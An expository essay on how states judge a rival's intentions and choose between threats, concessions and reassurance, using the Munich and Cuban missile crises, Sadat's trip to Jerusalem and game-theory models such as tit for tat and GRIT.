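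British ministers saw Germany leave the League of Nations, send troops into the Rhineland and annex Austria. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, the more hawkish ministers took such acts seriously while others dismissed them, and all the decision-makers in the study relied heavily on private assurances and personal impressions. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain told his sister that he thought Hitler would keep his word.

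Carter began his presidency hopeful about relations with Moscow. At the Vienna summit in 1979, he personally asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to end Soviet interventions in Africa. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter took the invasion as a rejection of his request and felt angry and betrayed. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, revised their views at different times, in line with their earlier beliefs. Members of the administration set aside intelligence estimates of Soviet forces because they found them of little use for judging political aims.

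Reagan changed his mind in the other direction, most sharply after repeated friendly meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Yarhi-Milo says in an interview with Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that American intelligence reports in Reagan's second term described Gorbachev's accommodating posture as a ploy to gain time while the Soviet Union grew stronger. Reagan essentially ignored these reports. If the analysts thought a greedy Soviet Union would make such gestures as readily as a peaceful one, they were right by their own assumptions to learn nothing from the gestures, but those assumptions were the weak point in their reasoning.

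Three cases are too few to show how leaders in general behave, and Yarhi-Milo considered Reagan's the easiest test of her explanation. The kinds of evidence she distinguishes also tend to occur together. The invasion of Afghanistan upset Carter personally, but it was also a costly action that would lead most observers to revise their views. She therefore reports some support for the explanations based on capabilities and on behaviour, though more for her own.

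Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their personal impressions of Hitler and Gorbachev, and Chamberlain was disastrously wrong. A personal impression is good evidence only if greedy leaders are bad at seeming sincere, and a leader who has risen to the top of a dictatorship may be very good at it. Weapon counts can be far more accurate, but they don't help identify a greedy state if a frightened one would have built the same weapons. Schaub found this problem in the American military's intelligence manual, which told analysts to go beyond an enemy's capabilities and predict its intentions but gave them little guidance on how.

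## Choosing a policy when the rival's aims are uncertain

A government that can't tell whether its rival is greedy or frightened still has to choose a policy, and it can begin by comparing the two mistakes it might make. Let *Cs* be the cost of threatening a security-seeking rival, perhaps through a needless arms race. Let *Cg* be the cost of conciliating a greedy one, perhaps through lost territory and a harder war later. Each figure is how much worse off the government ends up than if it had chosen correctly. If *g* is the chance that the rival is greedy, firmness has an expected cost of (1 − *g*)*Cs* and conciliation has an expected cost of *gCg*. Firmness is the better bet when *gCg* is greater than (1 − *g*)*Cs*, which rearranges to:

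*g > Cs / (Cs + Cg)*

If *Cs* is 40 and *Cg* is 60, the threshold is 40/100, or 0.4. In the earlier example of the government that held back a missile, the chance that the rival was greedy began at 0.5, then fell to 0.27 if the rival reciprocated or rose to 0.78 if it refused.

| Chance that the rival is greedy | Expected cost of firmness | Expected cost of conciliation | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
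| 0.27 | 29 | 16 | Conciliation |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | Firmness |
| 0.78 | 9 | 47 | Firmness |

If the probability that a rival is greedy is 0.27, a government that conciliates will sometimes regret it even though it made the right choice.

The stag hunt follows the same rule. A player who defects against a peaceful partner gets 3 instead of 5, so *Cs* is 2, and one who cooperates with a greedy partner gets 0 instead of 1, so *Cg* is 1. The threshold is two thirds, which matches the earlier finding that one-third trust is enough.

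Nobody can measure these costs precisely, but a rough range may be enough. If *Cs* is between 30 and 60, the threshold is between a third and a half. The advice at 0.27 and at 0.78 does not change, because both values fall outside the threshold's range.

As Schaub describes it, American planners in the Cold War often estimated Soviet intentions by combining Soviet capabilities with worst-case scenarios, without weighing probabilities. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome compares a loss of 60 from conciliation with a loss of 40 from firmness and always chooses firmness. If the chance of greed were only 5%, firmness would have an expected loss of 38, against 3 for conciliation.

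### What the rule leaves out

At 0.5, firmness is the better choice under the rule, but a government that is firm from the start never learns how its rival would have responded to restraint. Suppose it first holds back the missile, then conciliates if the rival reciprocates and turns firm if it doesn't. As before, 80% of security-seekers and 30% of greedy states reciprocate. There is a 15% chance that the rival is greedy but reciprocates, for a loss of 60, and a 10% chance that it is a security-seeker but doesn't, for a loss of 40. The expected loss is 9 + 4 = 13, compared with 20 for immediate firmness. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the loss from the delay itself is less than 7.

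The test is useless if too many greedy rivals recognize it and reciprocate. In the earlier case where 70% of them reciprocated, the estimate fell only to 0.47, which is still above the threshold, so the government would be firm whatever the rival did.

A government also needs to be able to survive the test. Jervis observed in 1978 that a state that can tolerate being exploited can wait for its rival to move and then respond.

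The rule also treats the decision as final, although governments deal with the same rivals for years. They can make a small concession and stop if the rival responds badly, so they rarely have to risk the whole 60 at once. A greedy rival may behave well to keep the concessions coming. Such restraint is useful while it lasts, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence of peaceful aims.

The value of *g* can also change. A government's threats can change the rival's basic goals, as Glaser pointed out, so the correct estimate may rise from 0.5 to 0.7 within a year.

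### Van Evera's four conditions

Van Evera's MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest four conditions to check before choosing between threats and concessions.

The first is whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it. A government with large undeclared aims usually assumes that others suspect them, so it takes a concession as weakness. It makes early demands partly to find out whether anyone has guessed its plans. Threats are safest against such a rival. But some aggressors don't think of themselves as aggressors. Van Evera has in mind states like the kaiser's Germany, which he describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Such a government sees a threat as unprovoked, so appeasement may be safer.

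He also asks whether the rival's claims are legitimate and whether the rival believes they are. A state that gives up a province because most of the inhabitants want to leave sets a precedent only for similar provinces, while giving one up because a neighbour massed troops on the border sets a precedent for all of them. Standing firm is more dangerous when the rival sincerely believes in a bad claim. Britain rejects Argentina's claim to the Falklands, for example, but Argentines of very different politics believe in it.

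The third condition is the rival's strength, since a strong state tends to think its threats won any concession it receives. This condition seems less reliable than the others, because Britain's concessions to a strong United States around 1900 did not lead to larger demands. A strong rival can also do more damage if threats frighten it, so its strength makes it more dangerous both to concede to an aggressive rival and to threaten a fearful one.

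Van Evera's last condition is whether the thing demanded would help the rival take more. An apology or a share of a fishery adds little to a state's power, but a mountain pass or an arms factory may let the state widen its aims. Conceding something of the second kind raises *Cg* in the threshold rule. If *Cg* rose from 60 to 160, the threshold would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, and a government would need to be fairly sure that its rival's aims were limited before conceding.

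At Munich, three of the four conditions favoured firmness. Hitler knew that his aims went well beyond the Sudetenland, Germany was strong, and the territory contained the Czech fortifications. The fourth condition was the legitimacy of Germany's claim, which looked stronger because most of the inhabitants spoke German and many wanted to join Germany. Van Evera doesn't say how to weigh the conditions when they conflict, so a government that gave most weight to legitimacy could have used his list to defend Chamberlain's choice.

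### Need and opportunity

Lebow and Stein thought deterrence suited challengers who see an opportunity, and reassurance those who act from need. They expected deterrence to work when leaders want gains more than they fear losses, are free to hold back, judge the military balance reasonably well, and are vulnerable to threats the defender can credibly make. The defender also has to act early, because leaders already committed to a challenge tend to dismiss warnings. Lebow counted India's invasion of Pakistan in 1971 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 as cases of opportunity. Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980 was harder to classify, since Saddam Hussein saw a neighbour in disarray but also feared that its revolution would spread.

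The National Academies' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) similarly suggests going beyond simple declarations to reassure an adversary when a threat of force might trigger a pre-emptive attack.

The right reassurance depends, however, on what the challenger needs, which may not be security. The Argentine junta needed a success to show at home, so a British promise never to attack Argentina would have been useless. Egypt needed the Sinai back, and Israel returned it under the 1979 peace treaty, in which Egypt recognised Israel and accepted limits on its forces in the peninsula. Israel had to give up territory, so Lebow and Stein's advice can require appeasement as well as reassurance.

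### Policies that hedge

A government near the threshold can try to reduce the harm from either mistake. One way is to build forces that are good at defence and poor at attack, such as coastal missiles, minefields and hardened aircraft shelters. If these cut the loss from conciliating a greedy rival from 60 to 20, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67. At a 0.5 probability that the rival is greedy, conciliation now has an expected loss of 10, against 20 for firmness. Montgomery doubts that a rival can learn much about a state's motives from such forces, but they can protect the state even if the rival learns nothing. Jervis cautions that states that become safe by being stronger than everyone else can use their safety as a base for exploiting others, so their neighbours arm.

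Another hedge is to stand firm on vital interests and concede elsewhere. Britain gave up nothing on the Nile at Fashoda, but in 1904 it accepted French ambitions in Morocco, and France accepted Britain's position in Egypt. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest conceding on matters other than territory, since the link between retreating and facing new challenges was clearest when both concerned territory. The main risk is that a rival will assume it can take anything not declared vital. In January 1950 Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter in Asia that excluded South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June, though historians disagree about whether the speech made much difference.

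A government can also combine threats with promises. Levy notes that the political scientist Alexander George studied positive inducements alongside coercive threats. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* argues that threats are useful more often than assurances, because rivals usually prefer a range of settlements to war and a threat can secure a better one. Assurances are needed only when war would break out without them.

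Combining threats and promises doesn't guarantee peace. In *Modeling threats and promises*, Zagare and Kilgour built a model of carrot-and-stick diplomacy to explain the Munich crisis. When the players are unsure of each other's preferences, the model always has a stable outcome in which nobody challenges the status quo, but all-out conflict also becomes possible.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy could not be sure why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. Khrushchev might have wanted leverage over Berlin, which he had been threatening since 1958. He might also have wanted to protect Cuba, where the United States had sponsored a failed invasion in 1961 and was still running sabotage operations.

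Twenty-five years later, three well-placed Soviet officials discussed the decision with American scholars and former members of Kennedy's government. They mentioned fear of an invasion of Cuba, the Soviet Union's inferiority in long-range missiles and a wish for equal status, but disagreed about which had mattered most. An American attempt at deterrence had added to the fear. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, had announced in a speech meant to restrain Khrushchev that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the Soviet officials that the administration had not intended to invade Cuba, but accepted that its covert operations had suggested otherwise.

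Kennedy combined a threat with promises. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, while American forces prepared for air strikes and an invasion. Khrushchev offered on 26 October to remove the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy agreed not to invade if the missiles in Cuba were removed under inspection. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would go within a few months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Robert also warned that time was short. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

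The settlement made sense whichever motive was stronger. If Khrushchev was afraid for Cuba, the pledge gave him much of what he wanted. If he was looking for an advantage, the blockade and the threat of invasion made it too dangerous to pursue. The concessions were also not cumulative, in Van Evera's terms, meaning that they would have done little to help a greedy rival make further gains. The Jupiters were obsolete and easy to destroy from the air, and the United States could replace them with missiles on submarines.

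For years most Americans knew about the blockade but not about the deal to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, so the Cuban missile crisis looked like a victory for firmness. Schelling treated such crises as contests in which both sides raise the risk of war until one gives way. Zagare (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged Schelling's explanation inconsistent with the consensus interpretation and found other game-theoretic accounts incomplete or deficient too.

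It is harder to say how much each part of the mixture contributed. In *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali use Soviet records to show that Khrushchev was already arguing for retreat when Dobrynin's report of the Turkish offer reached the leadership. The threat and the public pledge may therefore have been enough. The two governments also took enormous risks. Soviet troops shot down an American plane over Cuba on 27 October without Moscow's approval, and Washington didn't know that they had short-range nuclear weapons on the island.

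### Can a mixed policy send a clear message?

Critics of policies that mix threats with concessions argue that a greedy government will focus on the concession and conclude that pressure works, while a frightened one will focus on the threat and dismiss the concession as a trick. Jervis's work on perception makes this a serious worry, since leaders tend to interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe.

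The political scientist Reid Pauly's answer depends on keeping both the threat and the promise conditional. The threat applies if the rival defies the demand and the promise applies if it complies, so the two don't contradict each other. The threat also needs the promise because, as Pauly points out in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), even a severe and highly credible threat can fail if the target expects to suffer whatever it does.

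Suppose the target loses 10 by complying and 40 if it is punished. If *r* is the chance of punishment after defiance and *s* the chance of punishment after compliance, the target should comply when 10 + 40*s* is less than 40*r*, which means *r* − *s* must be greater than 0.25. With *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.1, the gap is 0.4 and the target complies. Now suppose the coercer masses an invasion force on the border. This raises *r* to 0.9, but it also raises *s* to 0.7, because the target suspects that the invasion will come anyway. The threat is much more believable, but the gap has shrunk to 0.2, so the target defies it. Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba lowered *s* by giving Khrushchev a reason to think that removing the missiles would not clear the way for an invasion.

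In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly calls this problem the assurance dilemma and uses it to help explain why strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. His examples are the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, he applies related reasoning to North Korea. He distinguishes deterring an attack from compellence, using threats to make a rival do something, such as give up its nuclear weapons. Because compellence can undermine deterrence, he wants military signals in Korea to support only deterrence and conventional arms control to provide reassurance.

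The value of even a clear conditional promise depends on the government's ability to keep it. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

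## The main reassurance strategies

Coercive assurance is Pauly's term for a promise to spare a rival if it complies with a demand, like the promise Gaddafi relied on. Officials use similar words for reassuring an adversary and reassuring an ally, but the first isn't tied to a demand and the second is a promise to defend the ally.

Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, traces the idea of coercive assurance to Schelling. Power makes a state's threat more credible but its promise less so, because the target of a very strong state has more reason to worry that it will be attacked even if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, add that a reputation for restraint matters as well as power. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions. Pauly thinks that Iran then refused a new bargain, even though the economic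 threat was about as severe as before, because it expected the United States to break that one too.

Lebow and Stein brought the idea of reassuring an adversary into the study of deterrence in their 1987 article "Beyond Deterrence", and Stein developed the theory in 1991. Knopf lists the five strategies they identified: self-restraint, norms of competition, limited security regimes, irrevocable commitments and reciprocity. Reciprocity includes Osgood's GRIT and tit for tat, in which a state cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. The other four strategies depend less on an exchange of matching steps.

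### Self-restraint

A state practises self-restraint when it chooses not to do something it could, such as deploying a missile or seizing a weakly defended island, and asks for nothing in return. Like other costly signals, restraint is usually harder for a greedy state. It may also help even if it convinces no one. If the rival's leaders feel cornered, as Lebow and Stein thought many challengers did, restraint at least avoids adding to the pressure on them.

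The strategy works less well when the state holding back is growing stronger. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had shown no significant wish to overturn the American-led order and cooperated with many of its institutions. Some American observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation let its economy grow without provoking the United States to contain it.

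A greedy rising state can have an incentive to delay expansion. Suppose it might gain 10 by expanding now but lose 25 to the containment that followed. If it waited until it was stronger, it might gain the same 10 and lose only 5. It would therefore do better to wait, and until then it would behave much like a peaceful state. The United States remained unsure about China and hedged by competing with it in some areas. Restraint by a state at the height of its power would have been better evidence of peaceful intentions, since such a state has less reason to wait.

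### Norms of competition

Rivals can also agree to rule out certain moves while remaining free to compete in other ways. These norms of competition, whether written or tacit, can reassure both sides because each knows what to expect and can notice when the other breaks them. But both sides have to understand the rules the same way.

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement in Moscow. They promised to avoid military confrontations and accepted that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with this aim. The agreement also based the two countries' relations on equality. Soviet leaders took this to mean that the United States recognized their country as an equal superpower, with a right to help settle every major conflict. Many Americans took the agreement as a Soviet promise to stop exploiting conflicts in the Third World.

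These interpretations came into conflict after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. American critics complained that Moscow had known about the attack and failed to warn Washington. After the war, Henry Kissinger negotiated between Egypt and Israel with little Soviet involvement, and Moscow could complain that the United States was seeking an advantage of its own. In 1975 the Soviet Union armed one side in Angola's civil war, and Cuba sent troops to help it. Americans saw a breach of the agreement, while Moscow said it had never promised to stop supporting liberation movements. The two governments might have been disappointed in each other even without the agreement, but it gave each grounds to accuse the other of bad faith.

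An unwritten norm in the Middle East worked better. Each superpower accepted that the other might intervene to save an ally from a catastrophic defeat, and that it should restrain its own ally before this became necessary. In late October 1973, after Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army, Brezhnev warned that he might act alone. Nixon's government put American forces on alert, but also pressed Israel to stop and to let supplies through. The Soviet Union did not send troops, though it is hard to say whether the alert or the pressure on Israel did more to keep them out. But the norm at least applied to a recognisable event, the imminent destruction of an ally's army, whereas the two governments could always argue over what counted as a unilateral advantage.

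### Limited security regimes

A limited security regime is a set of agreed rules that restrain rivals in one area while they remain rivals elsewhere. It usually requires formal negotiation and often includes inspections, limits on where forces may go, or regular meetings about violations.

Four days before the Basic Principles Agreement, the two superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints.

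Neither navy had to give up a ship or leave any part of the ocean, so signing the agreement was weak evidence of peaceful intentions. The rules were still useful, because even a greedy state doesn't want to start a war by accident. They did less to prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to show that Moscow rejected their right to sail through its territorial waters.

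The agreements between Egypt and Israel after the 1973 war dealt with the danger of surprise attack. The first, in January 1974, moved Israeli forces back from the Suez Canal, put United Nations troops in a buffer zone, and limited the soldiers and tanks that each side could keep near it. Under the second, in September 1975, Israel withdrew beyond two important mountain passes. American civilians ran sensor stations near the passes, and the United States photographed the area from the air and gave both sides the results.

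These arrangements made it safer for each side to trust the other. In the earlier stag hunt, a country that a surprise attack could destroy received a payoff of −4 if it trusted wrongly, so cooperating was worthwhile only if its trust in the other side exceeded 71%. If warning gives the country time to mobilise and raises that payoff to 0, trust above one third is enough. Such an agreement could still fail if the monitors missed an attack or the government ignored their warning. Israel received many warnings in 1973 and still mobilised late.

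### Sadat's journey to Jerusalem

In November 1977, while Egypt and Israel were still formally at war, Egyptian president Anwar Sadat told his parliament that he was ready to go to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in search of peace. Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin invited him, and on 20 November Sadat became the first Arab leader to speak there.

In his 1977 speech to the Israeli parliament, Sadat tried to reassure Israel without reducing his territorial demands. According to the *Transcripts of Anwar el-Sadat and Menahem Begin Addresses to the Israeli Parliament* (1977), he said that Egyptian delegates had until then refused even to exchange greetings with Israelis at international meetings. He now welcomed Israel as a neighbour and offered to accept any international guarantees it wanted for its security. He described the "psychological barrier" of suspicion between the two sides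 as 70% of the problem. But he still demanded that Israel leave all the land it had occupied in 1967, including Arab Jerusalem, and accept a Palestinian state.

Lebow and Stein call such an act an irrevocable commitment. It can convince a suspicious rival because the leader suffers a loss before getting anything back and would find it very hard to reverse course. Sadat had consulted no other Arab head of state, and most of those who contacted him objected. An Egyptian leader planning another war would have needed help from the governments the trip was bound to anger. Sadat's public speech to the Knesset also made it hard to return to the old Arab position that Israel should not exist. In it he spoke directly to Israeli citizens, whose support for peace made it easier for Begin to respond.

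Israel's generals were harder to convince. Four years earlier, Sadat had ordered a surprise attack on their country. The IDF Archives' *Sadat visit in Israel* describes a General Staff meeting a few days after he landed, where officers disagreed about whether the visit was a ruse. The chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, said he had orders to prepare the units in charge of war reserve stores for war. The head of military intelligence, Shlomo Gazit, praised the speech but wondered whether it was a trick. Another general, Raphael Eitan, defended Sadat.

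The trip led to negotiations at Camp David in 1978 and a peace treaty in 1979. But it was less risky than it appeared. The Jewish Chronicle's *1977* mentions a secret meeting between Israeli and Egyptian officials in Morocco in September 1977. Moshe Dayan, Israel's foreign minister, met an Egyptian envoy there, and the participants later disagreed about whether Dayan had indicated that Israel would return all of Sinai. If Sadat believed that it would, he had good reason to expect a reward for his trip.

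Sadat still suffered for his initiative. He had told the Knesset that he had not come for a separate agreement between Egypt and Israel, but the treaty was one, and it produced no Palestinian state. The Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979, and Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in 1981. The features that made his commitment convincing may also have weakened his bargaining position, because Israeli negotiators knew he could hardly go home with nothing.

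### Comparing the strategies

The table's ratings are rough, and particular cases can differ. For example, a government that shows restraint by leaving its capital undefended takes a much greater risk than one that cancels an exercise.

| Strategy | Cost | Risk if the rival is greedy | Reversibility | Trust needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | Usually low | The rival may use the time to get ahead | Usually easy | Little |
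| Norms of competition | Low | The rival may exploit vague wording | Easy | Some, plus a shared understanding of the rules |
| Limited security regime | Moderate | Low if monitors catch cheating early | Possible, but withdrawal from territory is harder to undo | Little if outsiders do the monitoring |
| Irrevocable commitment | High | High, especially if it gives up land or forces | Very difficult | Enough to expect a good response |
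| Reciprocity | Low at each step | Limited to the latest step | Mostly easy | Little at first |

An irrevocable commitment seems suited to rivals who deeply distrust each other, because smaller gestures would be too easy to dismiss. But a leader has to trust the rival somewhat before taking such a risk. Egypt and Israel partly solved this problem by starting with two safer agreements in Sinai, which their armies had kept for several years by the time Sadat went to Jerusalem. In his speech there, he cited those agreements as proof that he wanted peace and said he had not come for a third such agreement.

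### When reassuring an ally alarms a rival

Protecting an ally often involves showing that one is ready to fight. Knopf notes that a nuclear state may keep a large arsenal ready for use to convince allies that it will defend them, but that the same arsenal makes its promises not to attack non-nuclear states less believable.

The Korean Peninsula has a similar problem. American bomber flights may show South Koreans that the United States will defend them, while showing North Koreans how quickly it could attack. Pauly is especially worried about signals that Washington and Seoul could strike first or kill the North's leaders. He warns officials in both capitals not to assume that Kim Jong Un believes they have no such plan, however obvious that may seem to them. If Kim expects an attack on himself, he has reason to use his nuclear weapons early, or to let subordinates fire them if he dies.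 A 2022 North Korean law refers to the "automatic" use of nuclear weapons, which may describe an arrangement like this.

Trying to reassure the North can also worry the South. After meeting Kim in June 2018, Donald Trump announced that he would suspend joint military exercises, which surprised officials in Seoul. But larger displays of force aren't always better for the alliance. Pauly cites research showing that operations South Koreans consider too provocative can increase public support for their country getting its own nuclear weapons.

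The conventional arms control he favours would revive much of the two Koreas' 2018 military agreement, which created no-fly zones, removed some guard posts and set rules for ships in disputed waters. Such measures can reduce the fear of a sudden attack without weakening the American promise to defend the South. But they are fragile. South Korea suspended part of the agreement in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite, and North Korea then abandoned it.

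### Does the rival notice restraint?

Restraint is easy to miss because it often means not doing something. Mercer's psychological argument suggests that even leaders who notice it may explain it away as a sign of the rival's weakness or a result of their own threats.

Yoder argues that this problem has causes beyond psychology, and that reassurance is generally harder to signal than resolve. A leader who publicly promises to fight for a territory will look weak if he backs down, but one who really means to fight can make the promise freely because he doesn't expect to back down. Most reassuring acts, by contrast, harm even a sincere state. If it cuts its army, for example, it is more exposed to every other neighbour. Peaceful states may therefore send only weak signals, which hostile ones can copy.

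They may also fail to cooperate for reasons that have little to do with hostility. In the late nineteenth century, Britain had to judge whether a rising United States wanted an open world economy. The Americans kept high tariffs, but they could have wanted an open economy and still preferred to leave Britain to maintain it. A state's good behaviour on one issue may also reveal little about its intentions on another. China's compliance with a trade rule, for instance, would not show what it intended to do about Taiwan.

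Yoder doesn't conclude that reassurance is impossible, and its supporters have several answers. A government can first test the rival in secret or with small steps, as Egypt did before Sadat's trip. It can keep its defences strong, so that restraint looks less like weakness. If the rival dismisses modest gestures, a dramatic one may force it to reconsider. Montgomery found that reassurance failed in two of the three cases he examined. Knopf thinks Montgomery paid too much attention to the balance between offensive and defensive weapons and overlooked the psychological effect a gesture can have on a rival's image of the sender.

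These answers are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Knopf noted in 2010 that scholars had studied reassurance far less than deterrence. The best-known cases are successes, which creates a selection bias like the one Achen and Snidal found in research on deterrence failures. Sadat's journey is famous partly because it led to peace, and similar gestures that failed are easier to forget.

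In January 1960, for example, Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million men. Western governments could explain the cut by his need for workers and his growing reliance on missiles. Eisenhower still wanted to know whether the Soviet Union had deployed long-range missiles, so he approved another flight by a U-2 spy plane. Soviet forces shot it down on 1 May, two weeks before the two leaders were due to meet in Paris, and the summit collapsed.

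## Whether reciprocating strategies work

A government that relies on reciprocity bases its next move on its rival's behaviour. It can follow the same plan whether the rival is greedy or frightened, a considerable advantage when the two are hard to tell apart. Tit for tat and GRIT are the best-known plans of this kind, but they call for different moves, and much of the evidence for both comes from games.

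### Tit for tat and GRIT

A tit-for-tat player copies the other side's last move, so each reply is the same size as the move it answers. If the other player defects once, he suffers one defection in return, and if he then goes back to cooperating, the tit-for-tat player does too.

Tit-for-tat is less helpful to rivals who are already hostile. Two tit-for-tat players who have both just defected will keep defecting forever, because each is waiting for a friendly move to copy. Osgood designed GRIT to break this deadlock. Under his rules, as quoted in a 1987 Clinton St. Quarterly article, one government announces a series of steps to reduce tension and invites the rival to respond in some form. It takes the steps in different fields, such as science and trade as well as weapons, and continues for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond at once. It accepts larger risks only as the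 rival reciprocates. A Macmillan textbook's summary adds that the initiator keeps its ability to retaliate.

| | Who moves first | Size of each step | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | Both players cooperate in the first round, then each waits for the other | Same as the other player's last move | Immediate retaliation |
| **GRIT** | One side, after announcing its plan | Small at first, larger if the rival responds | More small steps, with limited retaliation if the rival exploits them |

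Suppose two rivals are stuck in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, getting 1 point each a round, with 20 rounds to go. One starts cooperating but plans to return to defection if the rival is still defecting after five rounds. If the rival plays tit for tat, the initiator gets 0 once and then 3 in each of the other 19 rounds, for a gain of 37 points over continued defection. If the rival always defects, the initiator loses 5 points. The attempt is worth making if the chance of reciprocation is above 5 in 42, or about 12%.

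For a country with a sucker's payoff of −4, the possible gain falls to 33 and the possible loss rises to 25, so the chance has to be above 43%. This is why Osgood wanted the first steps to be small.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to enter computer programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score.

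Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 programs. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won, so they could design programs to beat it. They did not know how long each match would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod made the result famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In his view, tit for tat succeeded because it was easy to understand, never defected first, and was quick both to retaliate and to forgive.

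Tit for tat won without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. Against a program that always defects, it loses 199 to 204 over 200 rounds, because it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. But two tit-for-tat programs get 600 each from their match, while two constant defectors get 200 each. How well a reciprocator does therefore depends on meeting others who will cooperate. In a small tournament of two tit-for-tat programs and four constant defectors, each tit-for-tat program finishes with 1,396 points and each defector with 1,008. A single tit-for-tat program among five defectors comes last, with 995 points to their 1,004.

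Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. A more complicated program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in Axelrod's tournament, won 31%, so a different set of random numbers could have produced a different winner. The field was also unusually cooperative. Programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, partly because many entrants had written theirs to resemble tit for tat or cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a tournament of 272 strategies, the highest-placed of them was Borufsen's, in 16th.

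### What one mistake does

In Axelrod's tournaments, no program made a move by accident. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

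In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection, depending on who makes it. However rare the mistakes are, over a long enough match the pair will spend about a quarter of the time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and each player will average 2.25 a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

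Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would come out as its opposite. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program, which has ways of escaping alternating defections, finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. They caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have made their programs more forgiving if they had expected mistakes.

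A generous tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates after the other side has defected. Too much generosity invites exploitation, but the payoffs show where the limit is. Let *f* be the chance that the player forgives a defection. A rival that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it cooperates in the next round, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − *f*, which would cost it 3. The defection doesn't pay as long as:

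3(1 − *f*) > 2, or *f* < 1/3

A rival could also defect every time. It would then average 5*f* + 1(1 − *f*), or 1 + 4*f*. If *f* is below one half, this is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. One third is the stricter limit, so a generous player can forgive just under one defection in three without giving a rival a reason to exploit it. After an accidental defection, two players who forgive at this rate retaliate an average of two times in total before they return to cooperation.

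The limit on forgiveness depends on how much the rival could gain by defecting. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5.5 instead of 5, the limit would fall from one third to one sixth. A government would therefore need some idea of how greedy its rival was before deciding how much to forgive.

Another variant, contrite tit for tat, restores cooperation faster because a player who has defected by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating. But this works only when the player knows it made a mistake. If B misreads a friendly move by A as hostile and retaliates, A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn.

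### How people play

People are often slower to retaliate than tit for tat would be. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed their choices. When the gains from cooperation were large, many players waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and many were willing to cooperate again afterwards. When the gains were small, players were more likely to defect throughout. In another game with random errors, individuals and groups chose from a long list of strategies. Both picked constant defection most often, but groups used forgiving strategies and tit for tat more than individuals did.

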